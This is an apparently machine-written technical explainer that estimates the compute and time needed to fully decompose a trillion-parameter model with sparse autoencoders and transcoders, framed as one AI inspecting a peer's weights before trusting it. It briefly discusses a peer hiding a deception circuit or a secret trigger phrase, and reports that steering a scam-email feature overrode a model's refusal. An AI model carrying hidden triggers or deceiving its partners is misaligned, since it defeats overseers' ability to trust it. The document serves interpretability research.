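# The compute and time needed for a complete mechanistic analysis of a frontier AI model

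## What a complete analysis consists of

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does from its internals. Researchers look for the concepts a network represents and the steps by which it combines them, then test whether their explanation is true of the network. So far they have explained parts of models. How much computing power and time it would take to explain an entire large model is a separate question.

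The compute and time needed for a complete analysis matter most when one AI must decide whether to trust another. Suppose an AI system is about to give money, or control of a computer network, to a peer model of about its own size and ability. It has a copy of the peer's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the peer responds to any input. Behavioural tests give limited assurance, since a model might behave well in a test and badly afterwards. The weights leave nothing out, but they have no labels explaining what they do. Would the first system have enough compute and time to analyse all of them?

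### Tokens, activations and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the list instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts that total into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the input, while the model's weights stay the same.

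Reading activations one neuron (one unit of an MLP) at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature here is a direction in the model's activity that stands for one concept or function.

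As a toy example of overlap, a network with two neurons can track three facts about a text: whether it is Korean, whether it is a citation, and whether it is a web request. The network gives each fact a direction in the plane of the two neurons, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for Korean, (−0.5, 0.87) for citations, and (−0.5, −0.87) for web requests. Each fact's score is the dot product of the activations and its direction (the entries multiplied in pairs and added up), with negative results set to zero. A Korean text gives the activations (1, 0), so Korean scores 1 and the other two facts score zero. A Korean citation gives (0.5, 0.87), so the two correct facts each score 0.5, half their usual strength. If all three facts are true, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and every score is zero. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most facts are false of most texts.

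To undo superposition, researchers train a dictionary, a learned set of features whose combinations approximate the activations:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations for one token, b is a constant offset, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on that token. Nearly all the f's should be zero on any one token. The most common kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds x from a few active features. Other kinds imitate what a layer computes. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 4,096 features represented the activations of 512 neurons.

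It is hard to imagine a complete analysis that doesn't split the space of a model's possible internal states into parts that people can understand separately. Bricken and colleagues point out that this space grows exponentially with the size of the model, and they see no way to search or enumerate it without such a split. They take no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. If features are only a description, "all the features" has a definite meaning only relative to a particular dictionary.

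### From recorded activations to a verified circuit

A complete analysis starts with running a large body of text through the model and saving the activations. The interpretability company Goodfire did this for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, it recorded activations for 3 billion tokens overnight and then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them.

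Training the dictionary yields features identified only by number. Explaining a feature means working out which inputs activate it and how it affects the rest of the computation. For example, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2024) reports a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on a picture of it.

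The next step is tracing. An attribution graph maps which active features caused which others on one input, and which of them produced the output. For the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of", the graph might have an arrow from the bridge feature to a San Francisco feature, and another from there to the next word. Features and connections that carry out the same computation on many inputs form a circuit.

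The last step is to verify the explanation, usually by changing a feature and checking that the output changes as the explanation predicts. When Anthropic's researchers amplified the bridge feature and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified a feature for scam emails, the model drafted a scam email that it would normally have refused to write.

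*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, divides the same work into decomposition, description and validation. According to the review, when validation fails, researchers must go back and improve either the description or the decomposition. Each failed check can therefore add the compute and time needed to repeat an earlier step.

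A less demanding approach, which the review calls concept-based interpretability, starts with a list of concepts, such as deception, and looks for parts of the model that correspond to them. It can miss mechanisms that aren't on the list. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic) with Fourier transforms, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect and would not have listed beforehand. An analysis that aims to miss nothing therefore has to start from the network.

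### The reference model and the units

Compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single additions or multiplications. An H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, but few workloads reach that rate. At half the peak rate, one chip performs 0.5 × 10^15 × 3,600, or about 1.8 × 10^18, FLOP in an hour. This amount of work is one H100-hour.

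Estimates also need a model of known size. The leading companies do not publish the dimensions of their best models, but *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a trillion-parameter model in detail. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that most of its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
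|---|---|---|
| Parameters (weights) | 1.04 trillion | *Kimi K2* |
| Parameters active per token | 32.6 billion | *Kimi K2* |
| Layers | 61 | *Kimi K2* |
| Width of the residual stream | 7,168 numbers | *Kimi K2* |
| Experts in a mixture-of-experts layer | 384, of which 8 run per token, plus 1 shared | *Kimi K2* |
| Training text | 15.5 trillion tokens | *Kimi K2* |
| Compute to process one token | 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP | 2 × active parameters |
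| Compute to train | 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.7 million H100-hours | 6 × active parameters × tokens |

The last two rows are estimates based on a standard rule of thumb. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, hence the factor of 2. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about 4 more operations per active parameter, so the factor becomes 6. Multiplying 6 by 32.6 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This excludes the later training that turns the text predictor into an assistant.

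An H100-hour measures computing work, so the waiting time depends on how many chips run at once. Ten thousand H100s would take about a week to do 1.7 million H100-hours of work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the data centre Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, which would need about two and a half hours if the work divided perfectly. The conversion from FLOP to hours is also optimistic. At 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP per token, one H100-hour should cover 28 million tokens, but Goodfire's recording run processed 14,000 tokens per second on eight chips, or 6.3 million per chip-hour. If those chips were H100s, recording took more than four times as many H100-hours as the conversion gives.

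From these figures, we can estimate the compute needed to read every weight once. If one copy of Kimi K2 read another copy's weights as text, at one token per weight, it would process 1.04 trillion tokens and use 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 2% of the compute used to train the model. Reading the weights this way is easily feasible, but it would not explain what they do together, which would take much more compute.

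Kimi K2 took far less compute to train than the largest models. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 165 times the estimate for Kimi K2. Figures for 2026 are scarce. Ritchie (2026) notes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that outside estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30 and that almost none exist for the past year's leading models. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That ceiling is 33 times the estimate for Kimi K2.

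Some frontier models may be larger. In a thread on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0 and guesses that the Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. Both figures are his inferences from prices and hardware. If the guess about Opus is right, each token that an inspector runs through such a model takes about 14 times as much compute as it would with Kimi K2.

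### Four meanings of "complete"

People who talk about understanding a model completely may mean very different amounts of work.

The most modest version is a list of all the features at one layer. Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet extracted millions of features from the model's middle layer. The company described them as a small subset of the concepts the model had learned, and judged a full set out of reach because finding one with the methods of the time would have taken far more compute than training the model. A first pass takes much less. Goodfire's recording run used ten machines of eight chips for six hours, or 480 chip-hours, which is about 0.03% of the estimated compute used to train Kimi K2, not counting the compute for fitting the dictionary. A full list takes much more than a first pass because rare features appear often enough to learn only in a great deal of text. A mixture-of-experts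 model probably makes this worse. Each expert in Kimi K2 processes one token in 48 on average, so a feature that depends on a single expert appears in only a small part of any sample.

The middle layer also shows only what the model has worked out halfway through, so a list of its features misses anything computed later. Listing all the features at every layer of Kimi K2 means decomposing 61 × 7,168, or about 437,000, numbers per token instead of 7,168. A single run of the model passes through every layer, so covering all 61 takes no extra runs, but storage and dictionary training grow with the number of layers.

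Even a full list of a model's features would not show how the model uses them, as Anthropic noted about its own results. The next meaning of "complete" therefore covers all the interactions between features, over all relevant inputs. If each layer had one million features, a purely illustrative figure, Kimi K2 would have 61 million features and about 1.8 × 10^15 pairs in which one feature sits at an earlier layer than the other. A peer model that used a single token of reasoning on each pair would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 40 times the compute used to train Kimi K2.

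An inspector would not need to check every pair of features, because few features are active on any one token and most pairs are never active together. An attribution graph includes only the features that are active on its input. The difficulty is then covering the inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible prompts of ten tokens. No amount of compute could cover them all, so "all relevant inputs" has to mean a sample, along with an argument that the sample contains everything important. If a model misbehaves only when it sees one secret phrase, almost any sample would miss the misbehavior.

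The most demanding version is a verified account of the model's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. Under the predictive part of that definition, a finished map of features and circuits is a hypothesis. The inspector has to derive predictions from the map, test them on inputs not used to build it, intervene to check that the proposed causes are real, and repair whatever fails. Checking each claim takes model runs beyond those used to build the map.

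Many purposes don't require a complete analysis. An engineer who wants to know why a model gets one kind of sum wrong can trace a few graphs and stop. An inspector that finds a working circuit in a peer for deceiving its partners can also stop, and refuse to trust the peer. It is harder for an inspector that has found nothing wrong to conclude that no dangerous mechanism exists anywhere in the peer. The strength of that conclusion depends on how much of the peer the analysis has covered, and measuring coverage starts with knowing how many features there were to find.

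## How many features a complete dictionary needs

Nobody knows how many features a large language model has. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, that they had no estimate of the number and did not know how they would tell that they had found every feature.

Theory does not settle the number either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) examines how wide a layer must be for a simple weighted sum to read each of its m features when at most k are active at once. It proves that a width of about k² × log m is enough, so for a fixed k, squaring the number of features only doubles this width. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so it gives no figure for Kimi K2, but it does mean that an inspector cannot rely on a rule such as "ten features per dimension".

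The best evidence on how many features a complete dictionary needs comes from an experiment in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that relates a dictionary's size to the rarity of the concepts it covers.

### The frequency threshold

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They called a feature dead if it stayed inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, 2% of the features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features.

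They then looked for concepts that had their own feature. They gave Claude a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary.

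To find out what the missing concepts had in common, the researchers repeated the test on chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts named by a single, fairly unambiguous word and counted how often each word appeared in text like the dictionaries' training data. Common concepts nearly always had features, and rare ones seldom did. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is about one appearance in 12 million tokens. After frequencies were rescaled by the number of live features, the relationship between a concept's frequency and its chance of having a feature was roughly the same in all three dictionaries.

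The evidence covers only concrete things with one-word names, and nobody has shown that a feature for deception or for a hidden plan follows the same curve. The word counts also contain errors, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Claude's own, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of a concept's frequency in each. If its frequency in the dictionary's text is what matters, an inspector could find a rare concept with a small dictionary by adding text about it, but this would help only with concepts the inspector had thought of.

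The same threshold gives the dictionary size needed for a concept of any rarity. To find a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues expect to need about a billion live features. Each feature needs one direction for reading and another for writing, so the dictionary for one layer of Kimi K2 would have 2 × 7,168 × 1 billion, or about 14 trillion, weights. That is 14 times as many as Kimi K2 itself has. If 65% of the features died, the dictionary would need 2.9 billion features to end up with a billion live ones. But Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept the dead share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features trained on OpenAI's GPT-4.

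Even checking which features are alive takes a lot of text at this scale. A feature that fires once in a billion tokens has a 95% chance of firing at least once in a sample of 3 billion tokens, the amount Goodfire recorded from Kimi K2 Thinking overnight.

A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens is also not very rare in a large model's training text. It would appear 15,500 times in the 15.5 trillion tokens that Kimi K2 trained on. Capturing a concept that appeared 1,000 times in that text would take a dictionary of 15.5 billion live features.

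### Why the threshold might follow Zipf's law

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the threshold reflects Zipf's law, the observation that the nth most common item in a collection is often about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If training finds features in order of frequency, a dictionary with N live features covers the N most common concepts, and the rarest of them is about 1/N as frequent as the most common. The millionth concept would be about a tenth as frequent as the hundred-thousandth.

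If frequencies fall more slowly than Zipf's law predicts, there are more concepts to find at each level of rarity. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ranked the features of two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often each one fired. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the frequencies fell as rank to the power −0.74 in one dictionary and −0.57 in the other, where Zipf's law would give −1. At those rates, covering concepts ten times rarer would take 22 to 57 times as many features. However, how often features fire can differ from how often concepts occur, and the Anthropic experiment, which counted concepts, fits Zipf's law better.

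### Why ten times the features can cost a hundred times the compute

Training a dictionary compares each token's activations with every feature, so the compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of tokens. A larger dictionary probably needs more tokens too. If a concept must appear in the training text a fixed number of times for the dictionary to learn a feature for it, a concept ten times rarer needs ten times as much text. On that assumption, which Templeton and colleagues also make, the compute grows with the square of the number of features.

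Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4, where the number of tokens needed to train a dictionary until it stopped improving grew as the number of features to the power 0.65. At that rate, a dictionary with ten times as many features needs about 4.5 times the data and 45 times the compute.

The table gives rough estimates of compute under both assumptions, relative to the largest Anthropic dictionary. They assume that the share of dead features stays the same.

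| Rarest concept covered | Live features | Relative compute, data proportional to features | Relative compute, data growing as features^0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 million tokens | 12 million | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 70 | 33 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 7,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 15.5 billion (1,000 appearances in Kimi K2's training text) | 15.5 billion | 1.7 million | 140,000 |

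Gao and colleagues point out that their trend must eventually break, because the data per feature shrinks as the dictionary grows. Their largest run used 40 billion tokens for 16 million features, so a one-in-16-million concept appeared about 2,500 times. If the trend continued, a billion features would need about 590 billion tokens, and a one-in-a-billion concept would appear about 590 times. At a trillion features, a one-in-a-trillion concept would appear only about 50 times. Nobody knows how many appearances a feature needs, so the true figure probably lies between the two columns.

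Better methods could lower both factors. Templeton and colleagues suggest mixture-of-experts dictionaries, which would compare each token with only some of the features, and training methods that learn rare features from less data. Inspecting a larger model has the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

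### Whether "all features" is a definite number

A model may not have the fixed set of features that these estimates assume. The smallest Anthropic dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each with a narrower subject. If this "feature splitting" continues as dictionaries grow, the number of features depends partly on how finely researchers choose to divide concepts.

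Larger dictionaries also contain new features. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart among the related features of the smallest. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) describes a way to tell new features from split ones by inserting a feature from a large dictionary into a small one. If the small dictionary's performance improves, the feature was missing. Otherwise, it may be able to replace a feature the small dictionary already had. The test shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. Leask also trained a sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of another dictionary and found that features in large dictionaries often break down into combinations of features from smaller ones. There may therefore be no dictionary size at which the list is complete and every entry is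 a basic unit.

Absorption makes individual entries unreliable. It happens when a general feature does not activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature already represents the same information. A dictionary might have a feature for Californian cities that does not activate on San Francisco, because the San Francisco feature already encodes that the city is in California. Anyone who interpreted the general feature as "all Californian cities" would be wrong about one of the most common cases, and a feature for lying could have the same kind of gap. More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and found that the smaller runs often had less absorption than the largest.

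Two dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights. Only 30% of the features appeared in both. Some of this difference may come from a lack of training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features with a close match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. They also proved that two runs converge on the same features if there is enough data, training succeeds, and a single set of features is the best solution. This guarantee does not hold if several sets are equally good.

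The largest study of random starts suggests that much of the disagreement is of this kind. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, and most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Individual unstable features mattered little, and removing four times as many of them did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones. As a group, though, they covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same flat surface.

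That is reassuring about typical text but less so for finding rare dangers, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured average damage. A feature that matters on one input in a million would barely affect the average.

### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts correspond to curves or curved surfaces, called manifolds, rather than to single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours this way. When they moved the activations along the path from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

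A dictionary can represent such a curve with a few features that span the space containing the whole curve, or with many features that each respond to a short stretch of it, which is called tiling. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries mix the two, with redundant and overlapping features. A curve has no correct number of tiles, and two training runs can tile it differently, which would explain some of the disagreement between runs.

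Tiling could also raise the cost of a complete dictionary. Michaud and colleagues modelled a dictionary as a fixed number of learned units, called latents, that training assigns wherever they reduce the error most. If every concept is a single direction, one latent covers it and the next latent goes to the next most common concept, so N latents find N features. A curve can take up many latents, because each extra one fits it a little better. The outcome depends on two rates:

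- α measures how quickly concepts become rarer down the list, with frequency proportional to rank^−(1+α).
- β measures how quickly extra latents reduce the error on a curve, with error proportional to n^−β for n latents.

When β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary. When β is smaller, common curved features take up most of the latents, and the number of features found grows as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the number of latents. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. With an α of 0.5, the value in their simulation, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger would yield about five times as many features. In one simulated case, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features because a single curved feature took up nearly all the other latents. At that ratio,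 a billion features would require more than 30 billion latents.

Some evidence suggests that real dictionaries don't tile heavily. When Michaud and colleagues let a simulated feature vary in strength as well as in position on the curve, as happens in real models, the dictionary used about two latents per dimension and then stopped adding more. Heavy tiling would also leave many latents pointing in almost the same direction, but they found few such latents in Gemma Scope. They leave the question open because the true values of α and β are unknown.

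### Whether rare concepts need features of their own

The estimate of a billion features could be much too high if models represent rare concepts as combinations of common ones. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". Together they identify New York City, so the dictionary needs no separate entry for it. A thousand features of one kind, paired with a thousand of another, can specify a million concepts. Some of the London boroughs without a feature may be represented this way, since the test counted a borough only if a single feature identified it. This would also explain Leask's finding that features in large dictionaries often break down into features from smaller ones.

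The number of weights also makes a billion separately stored features somewhat less likely. Writing a feature into Kimi K2's residual stream takes a direction of 7,168 numbers. If every feature needed that many weights of its own, the model's 1.04 trillion weights would have room for about 145 million features. This is not a limit, because features can share weights.

Composition makes the dictionary smaller but leaves some of the work to circuit tracing. A peer model might behave badly only when three common features are active together. The inspector's dictionary would have an accurate explanation of each feature but no entry for the combination. The inspector would have to find the combination by tracing circuits on an input that activates all three.

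### Deciding when a dictionary is large enough

An inspector who stops when reconstruction error, the gap between the real activations and the dictionary's version of them, no longer improves may stop far too early. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 5 million tokens, when only 2% of the features closely matched those of the full run. The error may also stop falling for reasons unrelated to missing concepts. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries and found signs of a minimum error that depends on how curved a layer's activations are. Low error doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary either. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reproduce activations perfectly with one feature for each possible state, and would explain nothing.

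Standard quality benchmarks are not sensitive enough to replace reconstruction error. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared four similar kinds of dictionary on 34 measures. Only seven reliably showed differences between the dictionaries beyond random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

A different approach comes from ecology. According to *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025), a zoologist on an island can get a good estimate of the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. Efron and Thisted used the same idea to study the words that Shakespeare knew but never wrote, according to *The Statistical Compass* (2026).

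An inspector could estimate how often new features will turn up in the way ecologists estimate how often new species will. Suppose it trains ten dictionaries of one million features each from different random starts, and 500,000 of the ten million features appear in only one dictionary. The chance that a feature from another dictionary is new is then about 5%. The inspector could add dictionaries until the chance falls below a chosen level. But splitting and tiling can keep producing new variants of old features, so the estimate may never fall very low. The dictionaries also share the same frequency threshold, so they will tend to miss the same rare concepts, and the estimate will not account for these.

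Leask's insertion test can detect features missing from a dictionary. The inspector trains a larger dictionary, inserts its features into the smaller one, and stops if none of them adds anything. This check takes more compute than training the smaller dictionary did. If compute grows with the square of dictionary size, training a dictionary twice as large takes four times as much.

The most workable rule is probably to set a frequency threshold in advance. The inspector chooses the rarest concept it wants to cover, say one that appears once per billion tokens, and trains a dictionary with at least a billion live features. It then tests the dictionary on lists of known concepts near the threshold, as Templeton and colleagues did with elements and cities. To check for concepts that are on no list, it can also run an insertion test on a random sample of features from a larger dictionary. The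 inspector could then say that it had probably covered most concepts above the threshold in a stated body of text. With a threshold of one in a billion, a trigger phrase that appeared 1,000 times in the peer's training text would still be about 15 times too rare to expect a feature for it.

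## Recording activations and training the dictionaries

A dictionary that covers concepts that appear as rarely as once in a billion tokens needs at least a billion live features per layer. To build it, an inspector runs text through the peer model, records the activations, and fits the dictionary to them. For one layer of Kimi K2, recording would take about 80,000 chip-hours. Fitting would take about 24 million H100-hours, unless the inspector uses methods that reduce the compute.

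### Recording activations

Companies run large models on inference servers, programs that process many requests together to keep the chips busy. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference server, to record Kimi K2 Thinking's residual stream at one layer while the model ran. The modified server recorded activations for 3 billion tokens in six hours on ten machines. At 100 tokens per second, a plausible speed for a simple script, this would have taken about a year.

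Goodfire got this speed by having the model read text instead of generating it. When a model reads a prompt, a phase called prefill, the server processes many tokens in parallel. The chip fetches a weight from memory once and uses it on thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic units stay busy. When the model writes, a phase called decode, each new token depends on the one before it, so writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, and the chip fetches the weights again on each one. The arithmetic per token is about the same in both phases, but in decode the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. Serving many users at once helps, though each pass still produces only one token per user.

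Dictionary training needs only the activations, so the inspector can use text that already exists. It may also want activations from the peer's own answers and reasoning, since a plan to deceive is more likely to show up there than in web pages. To get these, it has the peer generate the text once, then feeds that text back through the peer as a prompt.

Copying activations can easily slow the model down. Kimi K2 is too big for one chip, so each of the eight chips in a machine holds a slice of it. Goodfire copied the residual stream just after the chips merged their results, so it did not have to reassemble the slices. The copies went to spare memory on the chip, and a background process moved them to disk without holding up the model. The server also joins unrelated documents into one batch and cuts long ones into chunks, so Goodfire's code had to match each activation to its token. A mistake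 would pair activations with the wrong text and spoil the later explanations of the features.

The 3 billion recordings took up about 33 terabytes (TB) after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. A billion-feature dictionary needs roughly 500 billion tokens, by a rule of thumb explained below. At Goodfire's rate of 14,000 tokens per second on eight chips, recording them would take about 80,000 chip-hours, or eight hours on ten thousand chips. The recordings of one layer would fill 5.5 petabytes (PB, thousands of terabytes). The same run could record all 61 layers, which would fill about 340 PB.

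The inspector may not need to store the activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated in *Gemma Scope* (2024) that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days cost at least ten times less than generating them again. Storage made sense for them because they trained many dictionaries on the same activations. They add that generating activations on the fly is better when the training settings are known in advance. This applies to an inspector that trains one very large dictionary per layer, since the 80,000 chip-hours of recording are a tiny fraction of the compute for fitting.

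*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a software library for training dictionaries, cut the storage needed for activations by a factor of up to 3.6 by rounding them to 8 bits and compressing the result. The rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%, which could blur weak or rare features.

### What the dictionaries compute

A sparse autoencoder turns a token's activations x into feature strengths f, then turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂:

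f = σ(Ex + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Each row of the encoder matrix E is a direction for detecting one feature, and each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction that the feature adds back. The vectors c and b are constant offsets. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. One common choice, JumpReLU, keeps a feature's score only if it exceeds a threshold that training sets for that feature. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small:

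‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ controls how heavily training penalises each extra active feature.

A transcoder uses the same equations but is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It is more useful for tracing circuits because it replaces the MLP's computation with features whose effects on one another researchers can calculate directly.

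A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) links the layers together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a design in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For layer l, with input xₗ and MLP output yₗ:

fₗ = σ(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗf₁ + D₂ₗf₂ + … + Dₗₗfₗ

A feature can contribute at several layers. The matrix D₂ₗ, for instance, holds what the features of layer 2 contribute at layer l. A concept that persists through ten layers can therefore be one feature instead of ten, which makes the circuits simpler.

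CLTs take more compute to train because their extra decoders add many weights. An SAE or an ordinary transcoder with M features for a model of width d has about 2Md weights, because each feature has one reading direction and one writing direction. In a CLT for a model with L layers, a feature at the first layer has L writing directions and a feature at the last layer has one. If the features are spread evenly across layers, they have an average of (L + 1)/2 writing directions each, and the whole CLT has Md(L + 3)/2 weights. For Kimi K2's 61 layers, that is 32Md, or 16 times as many as ordinary transcoders with the same number of features.

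### The compute to train a dictionary

The rule for estimating the compute is the one used for language models:

FLOP = 6 × weights in the dictionary × training tokens

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule for SAEs. The rule also gives results close to the estimates Ameisen and colleagues published for CLTs on two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

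| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| Width | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Weights, from Md(L + 3)/2 | 67 billion | 403 billion |
| Compute, from the rule | 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Ameisen and colleagues' estimate | 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP (about 210 H100-hours) | 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP (3,844 H100-hours) |

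The rule gives figures about 5% higher in both cases.

Both sets of figures assume that the chips run at half their peak speed, and real runs can be much slower. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features at each of 16 layers, on 300 million tokens. By the rule, training should take 3.7 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 20 H100-hours. It took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours, nearly seven times as much. CLTs have to pass a lot of data between chips. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a CLT needs more network bandwidth for the same amount of arithmetic, by a factor equal to the number of layers in the model. Single-layer dictionaries are easier to train efficiently, and Lieberum and colleagues reached 51% of peak speed with an SAE of 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPU chips.

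### How much text a dictionary needs

Anthropic's researchers have used roughly 500 tokens of training text per feature. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens, or 533 per feature. The two Gemma estimates use 500 and 600. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and was trained on about 3 billion tokens, or 300 per feature. Ameisen and colleagues describe their training lengths as rough best guesses, so 500 reflects what has been done and may not be the minimum needed.

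These ratios count features across all layers, but every token provides a training example at each layer. In the Gemma 2 2B estimate, each layer would have about 77,000 features and a billion training tokens, or 13,000 tokens per feature. Gemma Scope's million-feature SAEs trained on 16 billion tokens each, or about 16,000 per feature.

For a single layer with a billion features, 500 tokens per feature is therefore a low assumption. It gives 500 billion tokens, in which a concept that occurs once per billion tokens appears about 500 times. The trend that Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4 gives a similar total of about 590 billion.

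The table applies the rule to Kimi K2. The SAE rows assume 500 tokens per feature, and the CLT row uses the size and token count of the Haiku run. The recording column uses Goodfire's speed.

| Dictionary for Kimi K2 | Training tokens | Recording, chip-hours | Fitting, H100-hours | Fitting, share of Kimi K2's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, one layer, 1 million features | 500 million | 80 | 24 | 0.001% |
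| SAE, one layer, 34 million features | 17 billion | 2,700 | 28,000 | 1.6% |
| SAE, one layer, 1 billion features | 500 billion | 80,000 | 24 million | 1,400% |
| CLT, all layers, 30 million features in total | 16 billion | 2,500 | 370,000 | 22% |

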